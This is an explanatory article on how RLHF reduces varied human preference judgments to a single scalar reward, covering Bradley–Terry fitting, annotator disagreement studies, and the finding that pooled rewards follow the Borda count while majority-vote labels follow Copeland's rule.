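# What Is Lost When Varied Human Feedback Becomes a Single Reward

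## How does human feedback become a single number?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of what those systems produce. Developers use it when nobody can specify in advance what a good result is. For example, there is no formula for whether a reply to a worried relative is kind. But people can usually tell which of two replies is better, even when they could not have written either, and RLHF turns those judgments into a training signal.

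The training signal has to be a number. The system being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Each response it produces receives a score, the scalar reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A person could in principle assign the scores, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is usually impractical because the scores would be needed constantly and immediately, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments and fit a second system, the reward model, to them. The reward model then scores the policy's responses.

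The method took its present form between 2017 and 2022. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare short stretches of an artificial agent's behaviour. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the method's later use in language models. People chose among four completions in 2019 and compared pairs of summaries in 2020. The method was then applied to question answering and, by 2022, to general chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Those systems are long out of date, but most of the theory is still about the method behind them.

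### One prompt, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether they can safely take ibuprofen with a glass of wine. Response A says that one glass with an ordinary dose doesn't harm most healthy adults, but that anyone with a history of stomach ulcers should avoid the combination. Response B says that it is safest not to combine the two, and tells the user to ask a pharmacist. A developer who wants to learn which behaviour to encourage can ask an annotator for several kinds of feedback.

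She could write her own answer. Such a demonstration would show the facts she chose, her tone, and perhaps a question back to the user about other medicines, but not her opinion of A and B or which parts of her text mattered to her. Developers mostly use demonstrations to teach the policy by imitation, before any reward is used.

A rater could say which of two responses is better. This pairwise comparison yields one bit, "A over B", which doesn't show how much better A is, why it is better, or whether it is good. Lambert points out in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that the chosen response is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

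An annotator could rate each response by itself, say 4 out of 5 for A and 3 for B. Ratings show how much better one response is, which a comparison doesn't, but one annotator's 4 may be another's 3. Kaufmann and colleagues favor comparisons here because the second response gives the annotator something definite to judge against, which reduces bias and inconsistency. But each comparison carries so little information that a reward model can easily learn to reward a feature that just happened to appear in the better responses.

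She could also write a critique saying that A is accurate, but that the ulcer warning belongs at the top and people on blood thinners need a warning too. This gives the developer her reasons and a suggested fix. (Kaufmann and colleagues instead reserve "critique" for a verdict on a single response, often just good or bad, and class written remarks as natural-language feedback.) Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject that written critiques are harder to collect and that few developers use them extensively.

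Last, she or her employer could write a rule, such as "never discuss combining medicines with alcohol without mentioning a pharmacist". Unlike other kinds of feedback, a rule directly covers prompts that nobody has thought of yet. It enters training indirectly, through the instructions given to annotators or to an AI grader.

### From judgments to a reward

The standard pipeline relies mostly on comparisons. The developer gathers prompts, samples two responses to each from a recent version of the policy, and sends them to annotators, usually through a contractor. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract of around $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. Annotators often have more than two options. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", while an eight-point scale in early work on Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had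 to favor one response. Lambert notes that almost everyone then reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Developers also split rankings of several responses into pairs, and they can turn ratings into pairs by matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one. Some interfaces include a "cannot compare" button, and developers usually leave those pairs out of the data.

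Next the developer combines the annotators' labels. Suppose 100 people judge the ibuprofen pair and 60 choose A. One option is to put all 100 labels in a single file without names. This gives a pooled preference, the share of annotators who prefer A, which here is 60%. The other option is to take a majority vote on each pair and keep only the winner, which makes a 60 to 40 split indistinguishable from a unanimous one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent deployments have used majority votes, on the view that the minority labels are noise.

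Then comes the fit. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns one number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers with comparisons, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns a gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training searches for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the loss

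L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where y⁺ is the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected one, and the sum runs over every comparison in the data. For a single pair the answer is easy to work out: the best gap is the logarithm of the odds. With 60 votes to 40 that is log(60/40), or about 0.41. Only gaps count, so adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

With many responses, the gaps between their scores must be consistent with one another, but the observed preference shares may not be. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted order then follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats a randomly chosen rival. A real reward model must also extend its scores to prompts and responses that no annotator judged.

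In the final step the developer trains the policy to raise the reward. Left to itself, this training would push the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the policy before this step, and β sets the weight of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

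KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the old one rarely gave. If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. If the starting policy gives A and B equal chances and β is 1, the gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, and the trained policy gives A 60% of the time, the same as the vote. If β is 0.1 and people's opinions stay the same, the odds are multiplied by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, and the policy gives A 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that aggregation errors which look minor in the reward can become large in the policy. The starting policy also matters. If it had given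 A 10% of the time, training with β at 1 would have raised that to only 14%.

### When does information count as lost?

Information is lost when two different states of opinion produce the same reward. This definition makes the complaint that a single score "loses" things specific enough to check. Econometricians study a closely related question called identification, which Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, defines as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same.

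The same 60–40 vote can arise in different ways. All 100 annotators might be unsure, each with a 60% chance of picking A. Or 60 might firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, with none ever switching. Or the 60 might find A slightly more to the point, while the 40 have seen someone bleed from this combination and think A's reassurance is dangerous. All three cases give a pooled preference of 60% and a reward gap of 0.41. The reward gap therefore doesn't distinguish wavering from disagreement, or record preference intensity, meaning how much better one response is for a person.

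The test also shows that the reward preserves the size of a majority, provided nobody first reduced the votes to the majority's choice. A 90–10 vote, for example, gives a gap of about 2.2. Losing information matters only if there is some reason to want the policy to behave differently in the two worlds. Leaning towards A seems fine in the first world, but in the third, plenty of people would want the policy to do something else, perhaps to open with the warning.

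There are four stages at which information can go, and the stage makes a practical difference, because it decides what a repair would take.

1. **What is asked.** The annotator who chose A had no place to say "unless the user has an ulcer". Nothing later in the pipeline can restore an answer that nobody requested.
2. **What is recorded.** She may have pressed "A much better", and the file says "A". Her name was known to the contractor, and the file omits it. Keeping another column in the data would be enough to prevent this.
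3. **What is fitted.** Even with her name in the file, a reward model that takes only a prompt and a response as input has no way to use it, and it returns one number per response in any case. The repair here is a different kind of model.
4. **What is optimised.** The rewards may still distinguish 60–40 from 95–5, but with β at 0.1 the policy gives A nearly always in both cases. At this stage the test applies to the policy instead of the reward.

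Arguments about RLHF often fail to distinguish these stages. A better reward model can't recover information lost at the first stage, and asking richer questions doesn't help if the third stage still averages the answers into one score.

### Hidden context

Much of what is lost at the second and third stages is what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is any information that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Let u(y, z) be how good response y is in context z, where z stands for whatever the reward model lacks. An annotator prefers A when u(A, z) is greater than u(B, z). The data then contain only the share of contexts in which A is preferred, and omit both z and how much better the preferred response was in each context.

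They give four forms of it, all of which could occur in the ibuprofen example. The most obvious is that annotators differ. A nurse and a recovering alcoholic may read response A differently, and the pooled file does not record which of them cast which vote. Annotators may also have applied different standards. In one part of Anthropic's public dataset from 2022, annotators judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness. A might win on helpfulness and B on harmlessness, and a developer who merges the two parts without labeling them hides which standard was used. The third form is information that only the annotator has, such as a drug-safety notice she read that morning. The fourth is random error, from tiredness or a slip of the mouse.

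The Bradley–Terry model is designed for the last of these. If all annotators share the same underlying rewards and their labels differ only through independent errors that follow a particular distribution, the formula is exactly right, and leaving out the annotators' names loses no information. The reward gap then also measures strength of preference, in units of the annotators' typical error. Halpern and colleagues describe this assumption as one of interchangeable annotators, whose conflicting labels are noisy observations of a common truth. The formula still returns a number for the other forms, but no one can tell from the number alone that the assumption has failed.

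### Who supplies the judgments in 2026

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He adds that many newcomers skip human data and use AI-generated comparisons or someone else's reward model. Those who use someone else's reward model also adopt the judgments of the annotators whose data trained it.

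The leading companies still use human comparisons. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to crowd workers, and Anthropic used the same words in June for the more capable Claude Mythos 5. Both documents also describe post-training (everything after the model has learned to predict text) as aiming at the values in a written constitution, so the comparisons are one of several inputs to training.

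The Chinese company DeepSeek has reduced its reliance on human annotation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses simple rules and test cases to grade tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, it dropped the conventional scalar reward model, which needs extensive human annotation. Instead, the policy grades responses using rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, and the developers needed only a small, varied set of human annotations. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents six open models from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and outlines a training process with no stage of human comparison. For the largest model, an automatic verifier scores outcomes in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. The outline includes preference pairs only in a brief step that stops two of the small models from repeating themselves, and those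 pairs come from the models' own looping output.

This change left the second half of the old pipeline almost intact. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether a coding agent's work will pass its tests, uses the objective given above, reward minus a KL penalty. The reward is +1 when the judgment agrees with the test result and −1 when it does not. This score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, so by the test for loss, there is little opinion to lose except that of whoever wrote the tests.

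That works where answers can be checked. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) contrasts reward models built on preferences, which apply broadly but can be opaque, with automatic checks, which are reliable but need outcomes that a program can verify. A program can't verify an answer to the ibuprofen question, or most other advice. For such prompts developers increasingly use rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual method, in which a language model assesses a response on each criterion and the results are combined into one scalar reward. A rubric for the ibuprofen prompt might give points for a direct answer and points for sending the user to a pharmacist. Whoever decides how many points each is worth settles, before training begins, the question on which the 100 annotators split 60 to 40.

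## Is disagreement between annotators noise or information?

If the 40 annotators who preferred response B in the ibuprofen example were tired and skimmed both answers, outvoting them does no harm. If they noticed a danger that the other 60 overlooked or didn't mind, outvoting them discards something a developer would want to know. Both happen, and most preference datasets don't record enough to tell which happened on a given pair.

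### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies disagreement using individual annotators' votes that earlier releases of two public datasets had merged into one label per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of 10,000 pairs and said whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated both responses in each of 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and the difference between the ratings served as the preference.

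The researchers counted a pair of responses as contested if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them felt strongly. By that standard, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement.

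Three of the researchers then read samples of contested pairs and coded why annotators might have disagreed. They could code several causes for one pair, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
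| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| What the model says it can't do | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement. In one case, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One unclear prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a type of database). One response was written as a server introducing itself, and the other displayed a command line ready for input.

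The last row covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. No row, including this one, measures carelessness among the annotators. Two responses nearly always differ in length or layout, so a researcher who looks for a sensible reason for a split will usually find one, even if the annotators clicked at random. The table shows that most contested pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about, but not whether these annotators were disagreeing about it.

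The hate speech dataset HateXplain offers some evidence on this question, because its annotators had to highlight the words that justified their labels. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports split votes on 950 of 1,892 test posts. On 405 of these, the annotators chose only between "hateful" and "offensive", so they agreed that the post was bad but disagreed about how bad. Annotators who chose different labels for these posts had often highlighted the same words. In 58% of such cases, at least half of the words that either person had marked were marked by both.

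This counts against simple misreading, but not decisively, because a hurried annotator would probably highlight the slur in a short post too. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three votes per post, a 2–1 split could still be one person's mistake.

### Standard models miss the disagreement

A reward model that registered disagreement would score the two responses in a contested pair almost equally. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models and scoring 500 unseen examples from each dataset. One of the HelpSteer2 models learned from the merged labels to predict scores on the five-point scale. Its average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points where annotators had agreed on a winner, 0.86 where they had agreed on a tie, and 1.22 on contested pairs. Where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap rose to 1.34, nearly as wide as when they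 had agreed on a winner.

The researchers also tested whether a small reward gap predicted disagreement between annotators. Models that give a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even the models trained on every individual vote failed to detect disagreement on pairs they had never seen. Reward models that predict a spread of scores did better on the same data.

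The hate-speech classifier that Muhumuza and colleagues trained on majority labels had a similar problem. It matched the majority label on 80% of the posts annotators agreed on and 58% of contested ones. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the majority on a contested post may be two people out of three. More worryingly, when the classifier got a hateful-or-offensive post wrong, it was still 71% confident on average. Training on vote shares instead of majority labels didn't significantly improve accuracy. A version with a separate output for each annotator was less confident in its mistakes (50%), but even less accurate on contested posts. The study trained no reward models, so it supports the result on preferences only by analogy.

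### When several answers are acceptable

When annotators compare responses, they have to pick a winner even if they would be happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They used 107 prompts on locally sensitive topics and assigned three participants to each. They illustrate the problem with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, with Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, and either date can be a fair answer. For 79% of the prompts, more than one response was acceptable to at least two of the three participants.

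That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had been an independent coin flip with a 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one majority-accepted response. When all three judges had to approve, 21.5% of prompts had more than one accepted response, compared with about 18% for coin flips. Participants were willing to accept a lot, but the responses they accepted may not have represented distinct points of view.

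The written reasons are better evidence for that. One prompt was about a village proverb. All three judges accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that read the proverb as a gentle invitation instead of an insult. Chua and colleagues describe such runners-up as discarded, which is true if a developer keeps only the winner. A reward model would instead give them a lower score. Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so their study doesn't show how far the runners-up would disappear in practice.

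### Differences between countries

If disagreement were only noise, it shouldn't matter which annotators a developer asks, as long as there are enough of them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who talked to 21 language models about subjects they chose. Participants rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the dataset includes a pseudonymous identifier and a profile for each person.

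The ranking of the models depended on where the raters came from. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell four places among participants in the United States, another fell seven in Asia, and a third rose seven in Africa. Some of this movement must be chance, because even random samples of 100 participants produced noticeably different rankings. People in different regions also ask about different things. But raters still differed within clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked.

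No model suited most people, either. In the US sample, the most popular model was the first choice of only 45% of participants when it appeared with three others. Before the conversations, nearly all participants had agreed that factual and fluent answers matter. Their ratings of whether a model should reflect their own values varied very widely, with an average of 54 out of 100.

Stable differences between groups need not mean that each person has a distinctive and learnable taste. When 530 of the participants returned two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning a model to each person's ratings was only marginally better than tuning it on everyone's ratings together.

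### Information that vanishes before anyone votes

People can only express a preference between the responses they see. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both candidate responses are secular, the vote records which is better written. A religious annotator has no way to show that they wanted a different kind of answer, so the dataset will show agreement that doesn't exist.

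Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how often this happens. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, each with four responses: two at opposite ends of a value dimension, one balanced, and one a language model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security ("survival") to personal autonomy ("self-expression").

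In every country, people's choices covered a wide range on both dimensions. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely, and another model judged where each answer fell. In English, nearly all the answers fell in the secular, self-expression region, which contained only 41% of the human scores. The human spread is probably somewhat exaggerated, because each person's score averages a limited number of choices and haphazard clicking would also scatter people around the middle, but neither problem affects the narrow range of the models' answers.

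Developers usually obtain candidates by sampling several responses independently, and independent samples from the same model tend to share its values. Across the models, a set of four contained at least one traditional response only 15% of the time and at least one survival response 30% of the time. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, since it varies the words more than the values. Asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction named neither value.

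The next experiment tested whether the wider choice makes preferences easier to learn. The researchers took prompts from PRISM, generated candidates in different ways, and had an AI judge always pick the response closer to a given value, such as tradition. They then fine-tuned models on those choices. When candidates were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more than the original model did only about half the time, no better than chance. This held even for PRISM's own responses, which came from 21 models. When candidates were chosen to contrast, the figure rose to roughly 70–90%. The simulated annotators had perfectly clear preferences, so the failure came from the candidates they had to choose between. However, the same AI judge also graded the results, and real people would be less single-minded.

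The team used contrasting candidates to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choice in writing for 44% of comparisons.

The disagreement figures of 39% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 depend on which responses the annotators saw as well as on the annotators themselves, which makes it harder to say how much people disagree. More varied responses might have divided the annotators more.

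### The case that much of it is noise

Many researchers treat disagreement as a defect in the data. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for example, estimates that close to 50% of the labels in the worst public preference datasets are noisy. If that estimate is right, those labels are hardly better than coin flips. But the method may be counting sincere disagreement as error.

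In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger argument because they compare ratings from the same person. They draw on research since the 1960s showing that survey respondents often answer questions on which they have no opinion, then give a different answer months later. In PRISM, they found 683 cases of one person rating two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant saw a model answer "Hello" with a standard greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In a second dataset, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words.

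It is hard to call the "Hello" ratings a point of view. Such inconsistencies also don't necessarily cancel out. In the harm dataset, removing the less consistent half of annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher. That doesn't prove the consistent annotators were the careful ones, since someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will also look consistent.

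Ghafouri and colleagues attribute people's inconsistent ratings only partly to carelessness. They report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content. Ratings of generic exchanges looked arbitrary. When an exchange involved values, people more often seemed to be weighing real considerations and settling on a different one each time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The researchers also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their evidence undermines the assumption that every split reflects a difference in values, but most of the repeated ratings in PRISM roughly matched.

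### Repeated labels and written reasons

Asking the same person twice can separate lasting disagreement from wavering. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that single anonymous votes can't do this however many a developer collects, and that repeats can. For any pair of responses, let D₁ be the chance that two different people disagree, and D₂ the chance that one person, asked twice, gives two different answers. Then

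D₁ − D₂ = τ / 2

where τ is the persistent disagreement. To compute it, count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, find each person's long-run average, and take the variance of those averages across people.

In the ibuprofen vote, which split 60–40, two randomly chosen votes from different people differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If everyone wavers, with a 60% chance of picking A each time, one person's two votes also differ 48% of the time, so none of the disagreement is persistent. If instead 60 people always pick A and 40 always pick B, nobody contradicts themselves, and all of the disagreement is persistent.

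The formula assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it will make the disagreement look more lasting than it is. Forced choices can also hide annotators who see no difference and pick at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting annotators abstain reveals how many there are.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice. In a test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of AI responses to their own questions, then judged them again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If the ibuprofen annotators changed their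 minds as often, D₂ would be 32%, and only 16 of the 48 points would be persistent. Ten people are too few for a general estimate, but the test suggests that people changing their minds can account for a large part of disagreement, especially when preferences are weak. A developer could learn much more by having each annotator repeat a few pairs, since the formula also holds for averages over a whole dataset.

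Having annotators label the same items again can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste. The remedy may be a clearer instruction rather than a separate reward function for each annotator, but researchers would need to know the annotators' reasons to tell.

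In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried using reasons in this way on a task that doesn't involve preferences. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. In one example, the first sentence said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction but later rejected that explanation, because a low minimum price does not limit the maximum. Two other annotators still found the explanation sensible.

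Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, but 37.6% of the 500 items had at least one label that nobody who chose it still defended. Removing those labels reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which eliminated about a third of the variation beyond a single label. Some annotators may have yielded to their colleagues' arguments rather than noticed a mistake, which would make the share of errors too high. The proportions needn't hold for judgments about chatbots, where there is often no correct answer. Community Alignment includes written reasons, which would allow a similar second round for preferences.

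## What does a pooled reward measure when people disagree?

When annotators want different things, they have no shared reward for the Bradley–Terry fit to estimate. The fitted scores instead rank responses by a voting rule called the Borda count.

### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Suppose the ibuprofen prompt has a third candidate, response C, which declines to discuss medicines. Sixty of the 100 annotators want a direct answer and rank the responses A, B, C. Thirty are more cautious and rank them B, C, A, because they prefer a refusal to A's reassurance. The last ten think a chatbot shouldn't give medical advice and rank them C, B, A. Every annotator judges every pair and picks the response they rank higher. The resulting vote shares match those in a counterexample by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

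| Response | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average share | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.03 |
| B | 40% | – | 90% | 65% | 1.17 |
| C | 40% | 10% | – | 25% | 0 |

B gets the highest reward even though A beats both B and C. The rewards follow the same order as the average shares, which are the Borda counts. A response's Borda count is how often it beats a randomly chosen rival. B ranks first because it loses to A only narrowly and beats C by a wide margin.

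This happens with any set of votes. Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and give a short proof. For a fixed prompt, let p(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer response y to response z. Assume the developer has unlimited comparisons, samples every pair equally often, and can give each response any reward.

1. Raising r(y) slightly changes the loss at a rate proportional to the sum, over all rivals z, of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y, z). Each term is the win rate the model predicts for y against z, minus the actual one.
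2. At the best fit this sum is zero for every response, since otherwise a small change in r(y) would improve the fit. So the average win rate that the model predicts for y equals the average win rate that y really had, which is its Borda count.
3. Let f(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all the responses, counting a response against itself as a tie. Then the Borda count of y is f(r(y)), with the same function f for every response. Each term of f rises with t, so f does too. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse.

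In the table, the fit predicts that B beats A 54% of the time and C 76% of the time. These average to the correct 65%, but only 40% of annotators prefer B to A. With one number for each of the three responses, the fit matches their average win rates but gets individual comparisons wrong.

Nothing in the proof requires people to agree, or even to be sensible. It does depend on which rivals the developer sampled. Without C, A leads B by the familiar 0.41. Adding C, a response that only ten people like best, puts B ahead by about 0.15, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. (A real reward model can't choose each score freely, because the same parameters score every response, so it follows the Borda order only approximately.)

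Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broad acceptability over depth of support. It tends to pick the compromise that few people strongly object to, and it gives lower scores to responses that some love and others hate. Critics of the rule complain that this rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the loss function, as well as deliberate safety training, may be part of why some chatbots feel like "the safe average." This is a prediction from the mathematics, and tone alone can't show which of the two is responsible, because safety training would produce much the same tone.

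### Taking majority votes first

If developers keep only the majority's choice on each pair, the fitted reward follows a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win. The labels are now A over B, A over C and B over C, so B's 90–10 win counts for no more than either of A's 60–40 wins. A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so A comes first. This step, which looks like data cleaning, changes the winner even though the same 100 people hold the same opinions.

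With labels this one-sided, the plain fit has no best answer, because widening the gaps between rewards always improves it. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty for large rewards, which gives a unique solution.

Some developers may get something like Copeland's rule without intending to. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With only one vote per comparison, the data show a winner but no margin, just as they would if each label recorded a majority vote. But one person's vote is an unreliable measure of what most people prefer. On a 60–40 question, the recorded winner will be the less popular response 40% of the time.

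Copeland's rule picks any response that beats every other one head to head, such as A, which Borda passed over. But it does not count the size of each majority. Neither rule accounts for how much the outcome matters to the voters.

### A majority that barely cares

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather read about something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, but poorer students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college.

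Suppose that for 80% of users, an answer without the grant information is worth 0.1 and an answer with it is worth 0. For the other 20%, an answer with the information is worth 1 and an answer without it is worth 0. Including the information then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, while leaving it out has an average benefit of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so users are much better off on average if the chatbot includes it. But the vote is 80 to 20 for leaving it out, and the fitted reward favors leaving it out by ln 4, or about 1.39.

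Now suppose the information is worth only 0.05 to the minority, perhaps because their school has already told them about the grant.

| | Minority needs the information badly | Minority hardly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the information to the minority | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average benefit of including it | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Average benefit of leaving it out | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Vote for leaving it out | 80% | 80% |
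| Reward gap in favor of leaving it out | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The right answer has changed but the data haven't, so the reward does not capture how strongly people hold their preferences. If the starting policy is equally likely to mention the grant or omit it, and the KL weight β is 0.1, training turns this reward gap into odds of about a million to one against mentioning it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a formula that shows why intensity is lost. It replaces the benefit of a response to each person with its percentile among all the candidate responses, then averages the percentiles across people. The result is the Borda count. A low-income student's favorite response gets the top percentile whether it is worth 1 or 0.05 to her, so the Borda count doesn't reflect how much she benefits from it.

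Trying to restore intensity later is circular if the estimate comes from comparisons that left it out. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) points out that two earlier methods designed to use intensity did this, taking it from a reward model trained on comparisons. In the grant example, that model would give 1.39 in both columns. The paper instead measures intensity by people's willingness to pay, which would be awkward here because the students who need the grant have the least money. Halpern and colleagues mention a signal that is easier to collect, the time an annotator takes to decide, which can carry some information about how strongly they feel.

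### When can votes reveal the average benefit?

Average benefit is a natural goal for a policy that gives everyone the same answers. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that a single policy serves different types of user best when it optimizes the average of their rewards, but that doing so requires extra information about the annotators. The grant example suggests why, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always rank responses by their average benefit.

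Their proof needs only two responses and two equal groups of people. Response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one world, B is worth 3 to the first group and −1 to the second, so its average is 1 and it is better than A. In another world, B is worth 1 to the first group and −3 to the second, so its average is −1 and it is worse than A. In both worlds the first group votes for B and the second for A, so any method receives the same even split, must give the same ranking both times, and is wrong in at least one world.

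The proof assumes that people always pick the response that is better for them. Halpern and colleagues show that the problem remains in general even when people who hardly care sometimes choose the other way, because the chance of choosing a response usually doesn't rise in a straight line with its benefit. If it did, averaging the votes would also average the benefits, and the votes of a large population would reveal what it needs. But the logistic function flattens out, so once a person is nearly certain to choose B, caring ten times as much can hardly add to B's share of the votes.

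Each person's benefit from a response can be written as the population average plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and have the same distribution for every response, a theorem guarantees that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average benefit. The theorem also needs a mild condition on the deviations, which bell-shaped and uniform distributions satisfy. It guarantees only the order of the responses, so the gaps between their rewards may still be misleading.

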